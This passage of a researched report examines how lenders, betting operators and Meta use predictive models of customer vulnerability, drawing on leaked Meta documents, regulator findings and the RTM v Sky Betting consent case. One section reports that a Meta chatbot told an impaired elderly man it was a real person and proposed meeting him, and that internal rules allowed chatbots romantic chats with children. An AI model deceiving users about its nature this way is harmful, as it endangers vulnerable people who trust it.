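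The same behaviour predicted protected characteristics, such as sex and disability, with what the researchers call very high accuracy. When they grouped people by behaviour, as marketing departments routinely do, the groups differed in these characteristics even though the researchers had left them out of the data. A company that deletes the disability column from its database may therefore still treat disabled people differently without knowing it.

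This is evidence of what a lender could do, but nothing in the study suggests that this lender exploited anyone. Kim and colleagues say that such predictions could help disadvantaged people or help predatory lenders find those who cannot afford to repay. The reported accuracy may be somewhat inflated because the researchers derived both the behaviour and the indicators of vulnerability from the same accounts, but a lender that wanted to misuse the data could do the same.

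### How well gambling models find harm

Betting companies have similarly detailed records of their customers. The companies publish little about their models, so Marionneau and colleagues judged the state of the field mainly from the 31 academic studies in their review. They thought the studies were probably a good guide to the commercial models, since some companies cite them as the scientific basis for their products.

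Betting accounts don't record harm, so anyone building a model to predict it has to choose a proxy. Twelve of the studies used answers to questionnaires, and five used self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks a company to bar them. Questionnaire answers can be inaccurate. Only a small minority of people with gambling problems exclude themselves, and others do so for unrelated reasons.

Timing is a more serious weakness. Most studies measured behaviour and harm over the same period, so their models identified people whom gambling had already harmed. Thirteen studies made some kind of forecast, but usually only for the following day. The researchers also combined individual bets or daily records into totals, typically covering one to twelve months. Monthly totals are often good enough for research, but they are of little use for helping someone while they are losing money.

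Most studies judged their models by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmed gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen unharmed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AUC can be misleading when few gamblers are harmed, and in most of these datasets the harmed share ranged from less than 1% to 20%. In the earlier example of a betting company with 100,000 customers, the low threshold caught 80% of the harmed customers and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. Those rates would give an excellent AUC, yet two-thirds of those flagged were unharmed. Only three of the studies used a measure that accounts for this problem.

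The gambling industry was involved in much of this research. Five studies declared direct industry funding, and another 12 declared no funding but reported connections with the industry. Only four made their data public, and many could not because a gambling company had not given permission. This doesn't prove the results wrong, but without the data, it is difficult for anyone else to find errors.

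McAuliffe and others tested behavioural markers of harm that a group of gambling companies had committed to using, and found that fewer than 1% of sports bettors ever crossed a risk threshold. Ghaharian and colleagues cite estimates that 1.4% of all adults have a gambling problem, rising to about 16% of those who play online casino games or slots. The gap between these figures does not measure how many cases the markers missed, because sports bettors differ from casino players and the people in the evaluation may have been at unusually low risk.

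For some years, gambling companies could probably have done better at detecting problem gamblers. In research for the charity GambleAware (2017), the consultancy PwC combined survey answers from about 10,000 gamblers with their account data. It concluded that online operators could already detect problem gamblers accurately using 22 markers from data they held.

Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, found that 30 days of betting data were enough to detect at-risk customers effectively. When they added customers' own answers, the AUC reached 0.76 to 0.85. Most of the improvement came from asking customers how many gambling accounts they held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. Operators can ask customers about accounts with rival companies, which they normally cannot see.

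### What operators recorded about their customers

A few gamblers have used their legal right to a copy of their data. According to the BBC's *Gambling apps*, a man it calls James went from gambling £100 a month to £5,000 in a day within three months. He was £80,000 in debt by the time he stopped. He requested his records from the British operator Sky Bet and from three data companies it sent customer data to.

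One of these companies, Signal, profiled James's behaviour for marketing and held 166 fields of data on him. The data included his classification as a high-value customer, the percentage of marketing emails he opened, and a record that he chased losses, which is a standard sign of gambling harm. Sky Bet replied that the data came from several third parties and included information it could not access. The profile therefore does not prove that anyone at Sky Bet knew James was chasing losses.

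Christl (2022) investigated the same operator for the campaign group Clean Up Gambling. His report, *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, found that customer profiles included indicators of personal vulnerability and addictive behaviour. *Consent banners, dark patterns, and GDPR infringements in online gambling*, by McGarrigle, Torrance and colleagues, summarises one customer's profile from that investigation, which contained 186 attributes. One was a "win-back" value of £1,190, the amount the customer would probably lose after returning to the site. This customer may have been James, so the two accounts may not be independent.

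*Gambling with Our Privacy* (Moody, 2022) quotes further fields from Christl's report, including one for susceptibility to promotions and recommended actions such as "win back" and "grow". A recommended action is close to an action rule, stored beside the signals it depends on. It is strong evidence that the profile was meant to raise revenue, but it does not prove that the company sent an offer.

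Suppliers of marketing software are fairly open about what they think operators should do. McGarrigle and colleagues quote promotional material from one supplier, Optimove, on discouraging withdrawals. It advised operators to offer a promotion to players who start to withdraw money, and a bigger one if they had not made a withdrawal in the previous three months.

Sky Bet's operator, Sky Betting and Gaming, also had rules for protecting customers. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a model called CRISP in *Reprimand Bonne Terre Limited T/A Sky Betting and Gaming* (2024). The model used about 80 features to calculate the probability that a customer would self-exclude. The company said it considered more than 30 flags when deciding whom to leave out of targeted marketing, including a high CRISP score, reaching a deposit limit, and having ever registered with GAMSTOP, the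 national self-exclusion scheme.

The ICO investigated whether Sky Betting and Gaming had deliberately misused personal data to target vulnerable gamblers, and found no evidence that it had, according to the ICO's *Action taken against Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent* (2024). It reprimanded the company only for sharing visitors' data with advertising firms before those visitors could refuse. In 2025, McGarrigle and colleagues examined 624 gambling sites licensed in Britain and found that 67% also processed personal data before the visitor had consented.

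The ICO's finding counts in the company's favour but is not conclusive. The company itself supplied the description of the flags, and the reprimand does not give the CRISP score at which marketing stopped. In a later court case, a company representative acknowledged that the company had treated one man's early-morning gambling both as a sign of harm and as a cue for offers.

CRISP could also be used either to protect gamblers or to profit from them. A gambler who excludes himself stops bringing in revenue, so a model that predicts self-exclusion also predicts which customers the company is about to lose, and a marketing department would be interested in much the same list.

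### Risk, demand or exploitation

Risk-based pricing is most convincing for payday loans, because many borrowers default and the fees from the others have to cover the losses. It hardly applies to gambling, where customers usually pay in advance. A customer who keeps betting to win back losses does not cost the operator more to serve, and giving him a bonus does not compensate the operator for any risk. Operators can more plausibly argue that every business looks after its best customers, and that they cannot tell from spending alone whether someone is a rich enthusiast or is gambling away the rent. That argument is much weaker if the customer's marketing profile also records that he bets to win back losses.

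Customer demand may explain some of these offers. People apply for payday loans of their own accord, and the payday study could not show that the loans made them worse off. Many card customers like a low introductory rate, and many gamblers want free bets. But demand for a low introductory rate does not explain why a company would put late fees on the back page, or make that page harder to read in letters to people with less education. Ru and Schoar found that cards designed for borrowing had higher late fees and more difficult back pages than cards designed for everyday spending, even though borrowers have a greater need to understand credit terms. A strong desire to keep gambling can be a symptom of a gambling problem, so a gambler's eagerness for an offer is poor evidence that it is good for them.

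Weak models can explain why a company fails to help someone, but they are a poor explanation for a marketing profile that estimates how much a lapsed customer would lose if he came back. Uncertainty about who is vulnerable is also a better reason to keep a customer's account open than to keep sending him promotions, because he loses very little if the company wrongly leaves him off a mailing list.

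The quality of a protective model depends partly on how much the company decides to spend on it, what the company wants it to predict and whether outsiders may test it. Lenders have a financial reason to keep improving their credit scores, but much less reason to improve their affordability checks. If a model is weak, its error rate doesn't show whether the company neglected it or could not have made it better.

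The evidence of deliberate targeting is broadest for credit cards, although the differences in fees were small. The gambling evidence is more explicit, but it comes from very few customers of one operator. Payday lenders did not need to target anyone, because a lender that ranks applicants by expected profit will accept people in foreseeable distress anyway.

A fairly simple test for gambling companies would be to compare each customer's daily risk score with the offers the company sent. The protective rule was working if promotions stopped when the score rose, but if they continued or increased, the company could not blame a weak model for failing to detect the risk. Operators should have both sets of records, but McGarrigle and colleagues found little public information about how operators use customer data, and could not establish whether marketing systems distinguish valuable customers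 from those being harmed by gambling.

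## What internal company documents show

Internal documents sometimes show why a company chose one use of a prediction over another, which customer records seldom do, because employees write down the options, what each would cost and who objected. A leaked document is good evidence that someone in the company knew a fact or proposed a step by a certain date, but weaker evidence of who made the decision or what the company did next. The leaker also chooses which documents outsiders see, and companies that call the selection misleading rarely publish the rest.

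The fullest set of internal documents comes from Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the two reporters' articles from late 2025, which draw on four years of papers by Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The risk score in these papers assesses whether advertisers may be defrauding Meta's users, not how vulnerable those users are. But the papers show in unusual detail how a company chose a threshold and a rule for acting on the score when protecting people would cost it money.

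### How Meta charged suspected scammers more

Businesses compete in an auction to show their ads on Facebook and Instagram. Before the bidding, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and that estimate determines how Meta treats the advertiser.

| Estimated probability of fraud | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| At least 95% | Bans the advertiser |
| Below 95%, but fraud is likely | Charges more to win an auction |
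| Low | Charges the normal price |

Meta developed the middle rule in 2024, and staff called the surcharges "penalty bids". The articles do not give their size, but an invented example shows how they can work. Suppose the winner of an ad auction pays just enough to beat the next bidder. If an honest shop bids $10 and a suspected scammer bids $14, the scammer would normally win and pay $10. If Meta counts only 80% of his bid, he has to pay $12.50 to beat the shop. He still wins, users still see the scam, and Meta earns $2.50 more. If he can bid only $12, his bid counts as $9.60 and he loses. The shop pays $9.60, so users see an honest ad and Meta earns 40 cents less than it would without the penalty.

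A surcharge of this kind drives out the scams that earn the least per ad, so those that remain may well be the ones that take the most money from each victim.

According to Horwitz, the documents describe the financial effect as mixed, since Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue. If so, penalty bids were a protective measure that cost Meta a little compared with charging suspicious advertisers the normal price, though Meta kept much of the revenue it would have lost by turning them away.

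The 95% threshold implies, by the reasoning surgeons use for ovarian tumours, that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. If the scores are accurate, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, yet Meta would keep selling ads to all of them. A ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers, so some caution is reasonable. But Meta had options between a ban and a surcharge, such as stopping a suspect's ads until he proved his identity, which would harm an honest advertiser far less than a ban.

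Meta tolerated more violations from large advertisers than from small ones. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access. Meta also found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, a Chinese company among its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deception. Meta responded by charging the company more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not give a date.

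### What happened to people who clicked

The documents describe one signal about users, which is whether they click on scam ads. People who do are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to each person's interests. Someone who has just clicked on a promise of guaranteed returns may be easier to defraud than someone who scrolled past, but the system registers only an interest, as it would for a click on an ad for running shoes. Meta therefore did not need to build a score for gullibility to show more scam ads to people who may be easier to defraud.

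But staff knew about the effect, and they already had a labelled score that could have corrected it. Meta could have told its system to ignore clicks on ads from suspected fraudsters, or to show people fewer of these ads after they clicked on one. The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports a stronger accusation, in which the California county alleges that Meta targeted scam ads at users who had clicked on similar ones. The documents support the claim that this happened, but they are weaker evidence that anyone intended it, because the system personalises all ads in the same way.

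Horwitz also bought test ads that promised a 10% return every week. Meta's Advantage+ tool used AI to suggest ten alternative versions, including one that began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta recommended that he approve all of them so that it could test them and spend his money on whichever worked best. He refused and ran his own version for a week. It reached more than 20,000 users, and one man who replied had been up all night looking for work.

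This kind of test selects the wording that attracts the most people, whether or not the offer is any good. If the offer is a fraud, each additional customer is another victim. The tool had no instruction to look for people short of money, but its suggestion would have appealed to them.

### How much revenue Meta was prepared to lose

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion. Another document attributed about $7 billion a year to "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it also counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later reached a lower figure, which he declined to provide. He added that Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending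 on safety, including work against fraud, and had gone ahead with that spending.

Staff put a price on several of the alternatives.

| Item in the documents | Sum |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from higher-risk scam ads | About $7 billion |
| Fines that Meta expected over scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Revenue that one enforcement team could give up in half a year | About $135 million |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
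| Possible cost if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

A February 2025 document barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from any action that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake, as well as revenue lost from blocking scams.

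Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager's words suggest that the team treated it as one. But executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points would be almost 19 times the team's allowance.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because when Meta blocks an ad, the next bidder takes its place. If the replacement pays 80% as much, Meta loses only a fifth of the revenue. The team could then have blocked $675 million of ads in six months, or about 19% of the higher-risk scam ads, without exceeding its allowance for lost revenue. If nobody took the space, the team could have blocked only about 4%. The allowance was tight in either case, but other teams and penalty bids could also have contributed to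 the target.

Staff regarded fines over scam ads as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. Higher-risk scam ads brought in that much about every 52 days. According to a November 2024 document, six months of this revenue, $3.5 billion, almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In the earlier condition for when protecting people is more profitable, a company may count on a low probability q of being caught. Here staff thought q was close to 1, but the penalty F was still too small to make protection more profitable.

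The same document indicated that Meta's leaders had decided to tighten the vetting of advertisers only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy, but other documents suggest the same approach. In October 2024 executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulation soon. Users elsewhere, who faced the same scams, would have to wait. In Taiwan, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta verified advertisers there after staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit on the island.

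Meta also protected people sooner when doing so suited its business. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and well-known brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers, who had more influence on revenue than a pensioner who lost money to a fake investment adviser.

### The team that halved banned ads from China

Meta's platforms are illegal in China, but Chinese companies may advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Horwitz and Tham found that, by Meta's own calculation, about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta created a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%. At 2024 sales, that 10-point drop equals about $1.8 billion a year.

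Meta then asked the team to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen again to about 16% of its revenue from China.

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He later added that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. The document's writer understood Zuckerberg's intervention as a reason for the pause. However, the reporters could not find out what he had said or what the "pivot" involved, so the document does not establish that he ended the work.

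These figures are strong evidence that Meta could detect the ads, since its staff had halved the share within months. The figures do not isolate the team's effect, because Meta changed its rules on agencies around the same time and scammers may have adapted. Meta restored the freeze in late 2024 after discovering that half the advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules, which suggests that it did respond to some of the evidence. But in February 2025 managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and would only keep China's share of global harm from growing. Stone said Meta made this choice to concentrate on the most serious risks to users worldwide.

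In an exchange from May 2025, Meta staff discussed 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. Most of the spending came from accounts with special protection, whose ads stayed online until a person had reviewed them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the big Chinese agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, but first wanted to check that the colleagues in charge of advertising growth did not object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

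This is better evidence than a strategy paper because the employees were discussing accounts they had already identified, and they gave their reason. But it is only one conversation, and a company as large as Meta must have thousands like it.

### Meta's dealings with regulators, and what followed

Checking advertisers' identities makes it harder for a banned scammer to return under another name. Staff thought Meta could introduce universal verification in any country within six weeks, and they planned to announce it in 2025. Leadership postponed the announcement, then cancelled it. Meta's position in the documents was "reactive only", meaning it would verify every advertiser only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

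Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads, to see how many scams it contained. To satisfy them, Meta employees worked out which words and celebrity names people used in these searches, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta later used the method in other countries.

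Stone said that removing the ads was not misleading, because Meta removed them from its platforms as well as from the library. He is right that each deletion protected users. But once Meta had removed the ads that regulators were most likely to find, regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the ads that remained. Meta's employees knew this, since they described the work as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

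The same difficulty affects a figure Meta offers in its defence. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement, but people report scams only if they think it will help. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudsters messaging them, so many of those users had good reason to stop reporting.

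Since the articles appeared, Meta has promised more verification. In Meta (2026), an announcement of new tools against scams, the company set a target for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. It also said it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. When The Record asked why the target was not 100%, Meta answered that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

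Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Ten percent of its revenue is now more than $20 billion a year, which exceeds the $16 billion that staff once projected from scams and banned goods. Whether that share is low-risk depends largely on how well Meta can tell an ice cream shop from a fraudster posing as one. In 2022, staff calculated that seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or poor products, Horwitz reported. Stone says Meta regularly shuts down such accounts, sometimes on the day they open.

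The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County followed in May 2026. The county wants civil penalties, a court order and repayment of the money people lost, according to Fortune (2026). Meta responded that the Reuters report behind the suit "distorts our motives" and overlooks its work against scams. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a judge dismissed a proposed class action by investors because federal securities law barred their claims under state law, a ground that does not settle what Meta knew.

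The largest threat so far came on 3 December 2026, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and it suggested verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses who use its services (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

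If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion. In 2024, staff had assumed that any settlement would cost less than the revenue from six months of the riskiest ads. A fine near the maximum would exceed 20 months of that revenue, although the Commission may well impose much less.

### Teenagers who felt "worthless"

On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document about teenagers as young as 14. According to Dixit in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document claimed that Facebook's algorithms could work out when young people felt "worthless", "insecure", "anxious" or a "failure" by analysing what they posted and whom they interacted with. It also explained how advertisers could reach them when they "need a confidence boost".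 Facebook had prepared the document for a major Australian bank, according to Vice.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that Facebook had never used it to target ads, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. The company admitted that the work had not gone through its normal review.

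The denial is specific, and the leaked document does not disprove it. A sales presentation may describe what a company could do, or wants a client to think it could do, without proving that anyone did. But an advertiser would not need data about individuals to use the research. The document also described how young people's emotions changed over the week, with Monday to Thursday devoted to "building confidence". A cosmetics company could buy ads on those days to reach more teenagers who felt insecure, without knowing who they were.

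Eight years later, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, contradicted the denial under oath. She told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless, and that it shared this information with advertisers and told them it was a good time to show an ad (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, for example, Facebook treated this as a signal that the girl might buy a beauty product.

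Senator Marsha Blackburn said that Wynn-Williams, in her memoir, called the 2017 denial a lie and accused the company of refusing to audit the practice. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document Wynn-Williams had supplied showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. Meta had already dismissed the memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations against its executives.

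Wynn-Williams's evidence makes the denial harder to accept, because she was a senior employee with access to the company's leaders and could have been prosecuted for lying to the Senate. However, she worked in public policy, not advertising sales, and was in a bitter dispute with Meta, which had fired her. Her examples also describe a signal about an individual girl, while Facebook had insisted that its data were aggregated. Records of an actual campaign, showing what an advertiser requested and who saw the ads, could settle the matter, but the evidence made public in these accounts includes no such records.

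### What Instagram showed teenagers unhappy with their bodies

By contrast, Meta's study of Instagram measured what users actually saw, because its researchers checked a sample of the posts shown to teenagers by hand. Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more content related to eating disorders. They also saw more content that Meta classed as "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" or "suffering", which made up 27% of what they saw, against 13.6% for the other teenagers, according to Reuters.

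The researchers had cautioned that unhappy teenagers may have sought out the posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. That makes deliberate searching a less convincing explanation, but teenagers also influence what the feed shows them next when they linger on a post.

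The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that might have been unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not surprised, because Meta had designed the tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of these posts were allowed. Meta had only recently begun building an algorithm to find them. So the recommendation system could learn from every teenager's behaviour which posts held their attention, but the company had almost no way to recognise that the same posts might be harmful.

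Parents, teenagers and Meta's own advisers on eating disorders had urged the company to limit such content. Stone said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram.

This reply has some merit. A company that did not care about the findings would have had little reason to commission the study, and penalising companies for what their researchers find may lead them to stop doing such research. But the document also means that Meta cannot claim it did not know about the pattern after the study. A federal judge in California has approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states in litigation over claims that the company hid social media's harm to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over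 Social Media Harms*.

### What Meta permitted its chatbots to do

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots are a written example of an action rule. The document, more than 200 pages long, allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and did not require them to give accurate information. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were mistaken and contrary to company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them.

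The rules also placed no restriction on a chatbot telling users that it was a real person or proposing to meet them. One Meta chatbot did both with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment from a stroke. He died after falling on his way to meet the chatbot. Zuckerberg had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to two people familiar with those meetings. Meta did not comment on the complaint or the death. The rules prove what staff had approved, but the evidence for Zuckerberg's complaint is the recollection of anonymous sources.

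## What court cases establish about knowledge and consent

Internal documents can prove that a company knew it was harming people, but that knowledge has legal consequences only if some rule creates them. Since late 2024, English judges have had to decide what a betting company owes to a customer who cannot control his gambling. The companies have mostly won so far, but the most important case has now reached the Supreme Court.

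### The Sky Betting case

Sky Betting and Gaming is the operator linked to the customer profile that estimated how much a lapsed gambler would lose if he came back. A former customer, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, sued the company. He said that in 2017 and 2018 it had tracked and profiled him and sent him personalised offers that fed his compulsion, so that he gambled and lost more than he otherwise would have. His claim also covered how the company selected him for marketing campaigns, according to 11KBW's *Significant Judgment on Consent in Data Protection/Privacy*. He was accusing the company of profiting from him, a more serious charge than failing to help.

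Under the European data protection law that applied in Britain, a company needs a lawful basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Separate rules require consent for cookies and marketing emails. Consent means a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear action, and the company has to prove it. To show consent, Sky Betting relied mainly on its records of what RTM had clicked, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026).

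| Date | Sky Betting's evidence | RTM's account |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | He clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner | He did not open the linked policy |
| 26 July 2017 | He opted in to direct marketing, which began two days later | He did not recall opting in |
| 6 April 2018 | He ticked boxes accepting new terms and a privacy notice, and kept his marketing preferences | He remembered none of it, and would have ticked the boxes to make the text go away |

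In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM had not validly consented to the use of his data. In her view, a company needed adequate evidence that a customer had actually understood and wanted this use or, failing that, had freely chosen not to look into it, as most people do when they skip a privacy notice. RTM had done neither, because his clicks came from what she called an "uncontrolled craving to gamble".

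The judge did not find that Sky Betting had tricked RTM. She thought the 2018 procedure was good enough for the company to assume that customers who ticked the boxes had probably made a real choice. But what was probable for customers in general could not establish whether RTM had made one, and she accepted his evidence about his own state of mind. She also accepted that he had wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it, and said the case might be finely balanced.

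Under her ruling, the company bore the risk that a gambler had clicked "accept" because he was addicted. If he had, the marketing was unlawful even if the company could not have known about the addiction. An operator could have reduced that risk by taking customers off its mailing lists at a lower risk score, so the ruling gave operators a financial reason to protect more customers. According to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026), she left compensation for a later hearing and was unpersuaded by a separate claim for misuse of private information.

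### Why the appeal court disagreed

On 21 April 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that the test of consent is objective. A court asks whether the person did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box. It then asks whether that act was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, based on what passed between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship. It does not consider what the person was thinking or whether a vulnerability impaired their judgement.

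Under this test, the requirement that consent be "freely given" still excludes consent that a company obtains by deception or pressure. It can also exclude consent to an employer or public authority because of the power they hold. But the imbalance of power has to lie in the relationship itself, and one customer's addiction does not create it.

Warby relied partly on the wording of the law, which treats consent as something a person gives by an outward act. He also relied on *Planet 49*, a European case about an online lottery that used a pre-ticked cookie box. The European court held that leaving the tick in place was not consent, because nobody could tell from it what the user wanted. An objective test can protect customers too, because a company that uses a pre-ticked box cannot argue that its customers were privately happy to accept cookies.

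His other main reason was the practical one that no system of boxes and notices could guarantee valid consent if a hidden addiction could undo it. Anyone selling alcohol would face the same problem, as would anyone dealing with a customer who had been blackmailed into clicking. He also objected that Collins Rice had measured the "quality" of consent on a scale with no clear units or identifiable threshold, so a company could not know in advance which customers fell below it.

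That objection is strong, but there is a reasonable case for leaving the risk with the company. It chooses whom to market to, earns money from the marketing and has far more information about gambling patterns than the customer. Warby acknowledged that the earlier ruling would have given companies a strong incentive to improve their systems, which some might want in order to protect problem gamblers. He thought that filling such a gap in protection was up to the legislature.

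More surprisingly, the appeal court held that the company's knowledge has no bearing on whether the customer consented. Sky Betting and the ICO, which had joined the case to assist the court, had both argued for an objective test with an exception, under which a customer's consent might not count if the company knew or ought to have known that he was addicted. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument, and the court rejected it.

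One of Warby's reasons was that a court would have to investigate both the customer's mind and the company's. If a customer raised the issue, the company would have to prove that his judgement was sound, or that it neither knew nor should have known otherwise. Another reason was that the law specifically requires companies to make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed when the customer is a child, which implies that they have no such duty where the law does not state one.

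If two customers tick a properly designed consent box, the company therefore has the same permission to market to both, even if its model gives one a 1% probability of gambling harm and the other 99%. Economists had already noted that naive customers agree too readily to the use of their data, and an objective test of consent does not correct that.

### What the appeal left open

Data protection law also requires companies to use data fairly. Warby suggested that marketing might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that some condition "overbore" the customer's will or compromised his ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code. Warby added that if a customer told the company about such a condition, his click might no longer count as "unambiguous". Nobody had made these arguments in the case, so his suggestions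 do not bind later courts. But if a court accepted the fairness argument, a company's risk scores would become important evidence, as would an admission like the one about early-morning gambling at Sky Betting.

RTM's remaining case may not test this, because his original fairness complaints were about Sky Betting's privacy notices. He said the notices gave consent as the basis for marketing when he had not consented, and that they did not make the company's purposes clear. To raise the issue, he would probably have to add a complaint about what the company knew. Lopez (2026), in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, however, expects the new trial to test the limits of fairness in marketing to vulnerable people.

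He also alleges that the company broke the rule of *purpose limitation*, which bars companies from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. He argues that the data revealed an addiction and therefore belonged to a "special category", like health records, for which the law sets extra conditions. If a court agreed, companies well beyond gambling might need a stronger justification for inferring that a customer is vulnerable, whatever they did with the inference. That could hinder attempts to protect vulnerable customers as well as attempts to exploit them.

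A company can sometimes use personal data without consent by relying on its own "legitimate interests". Sky Betting's barrister accepted at trial that a gambling company could not rely on them to market to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know he was one. Collins Rice made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds. A company's knowledge can therefore defeat a claim of legitimate interests but not a claim of consent, which gives companies a good reason to get customers to click to consent.

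Refusing cookies would have made little difference to RTM. According to the company's evidence, it built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and used cookie data for advertising on other websites, which was not part of his complaint. Customers can't withhold transaction data, because the company has to know about a bet to accept it.

After further argument, the appeal judges decided that RTM had validly consented to direct marketing. They sent the rest of his claim to a different High Court judge and ordered him to pay Sky Betting's costs of the appeal, according to Lopez, a partner at the law firm that represents the company. RTM then asked the UK Supreme Court to hear the case, and on 28 September 2026 it agreed in part. The court's summary of the case, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues but does not specify which the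 court will consider. One is whether consent is purely objective. The others concern the appeal court's procedure and its choice of a different judge.

For now, a click counts as consent to marketing whatever the gambler's condition. The law leaves the decision to the customer, even if he cannot turn down an offer to gamble. Only other rules can protect such a customer, such as the fairness requirement, licence conditions that restrict marketing to people at risk, or the law of negligence.

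### When a betting company counts as knowing

Negligence looks like a better basis for a claim because it depends largely on what a company knew or should have known. But two claims against Betfair, another British operator, show how hard that is to prove.

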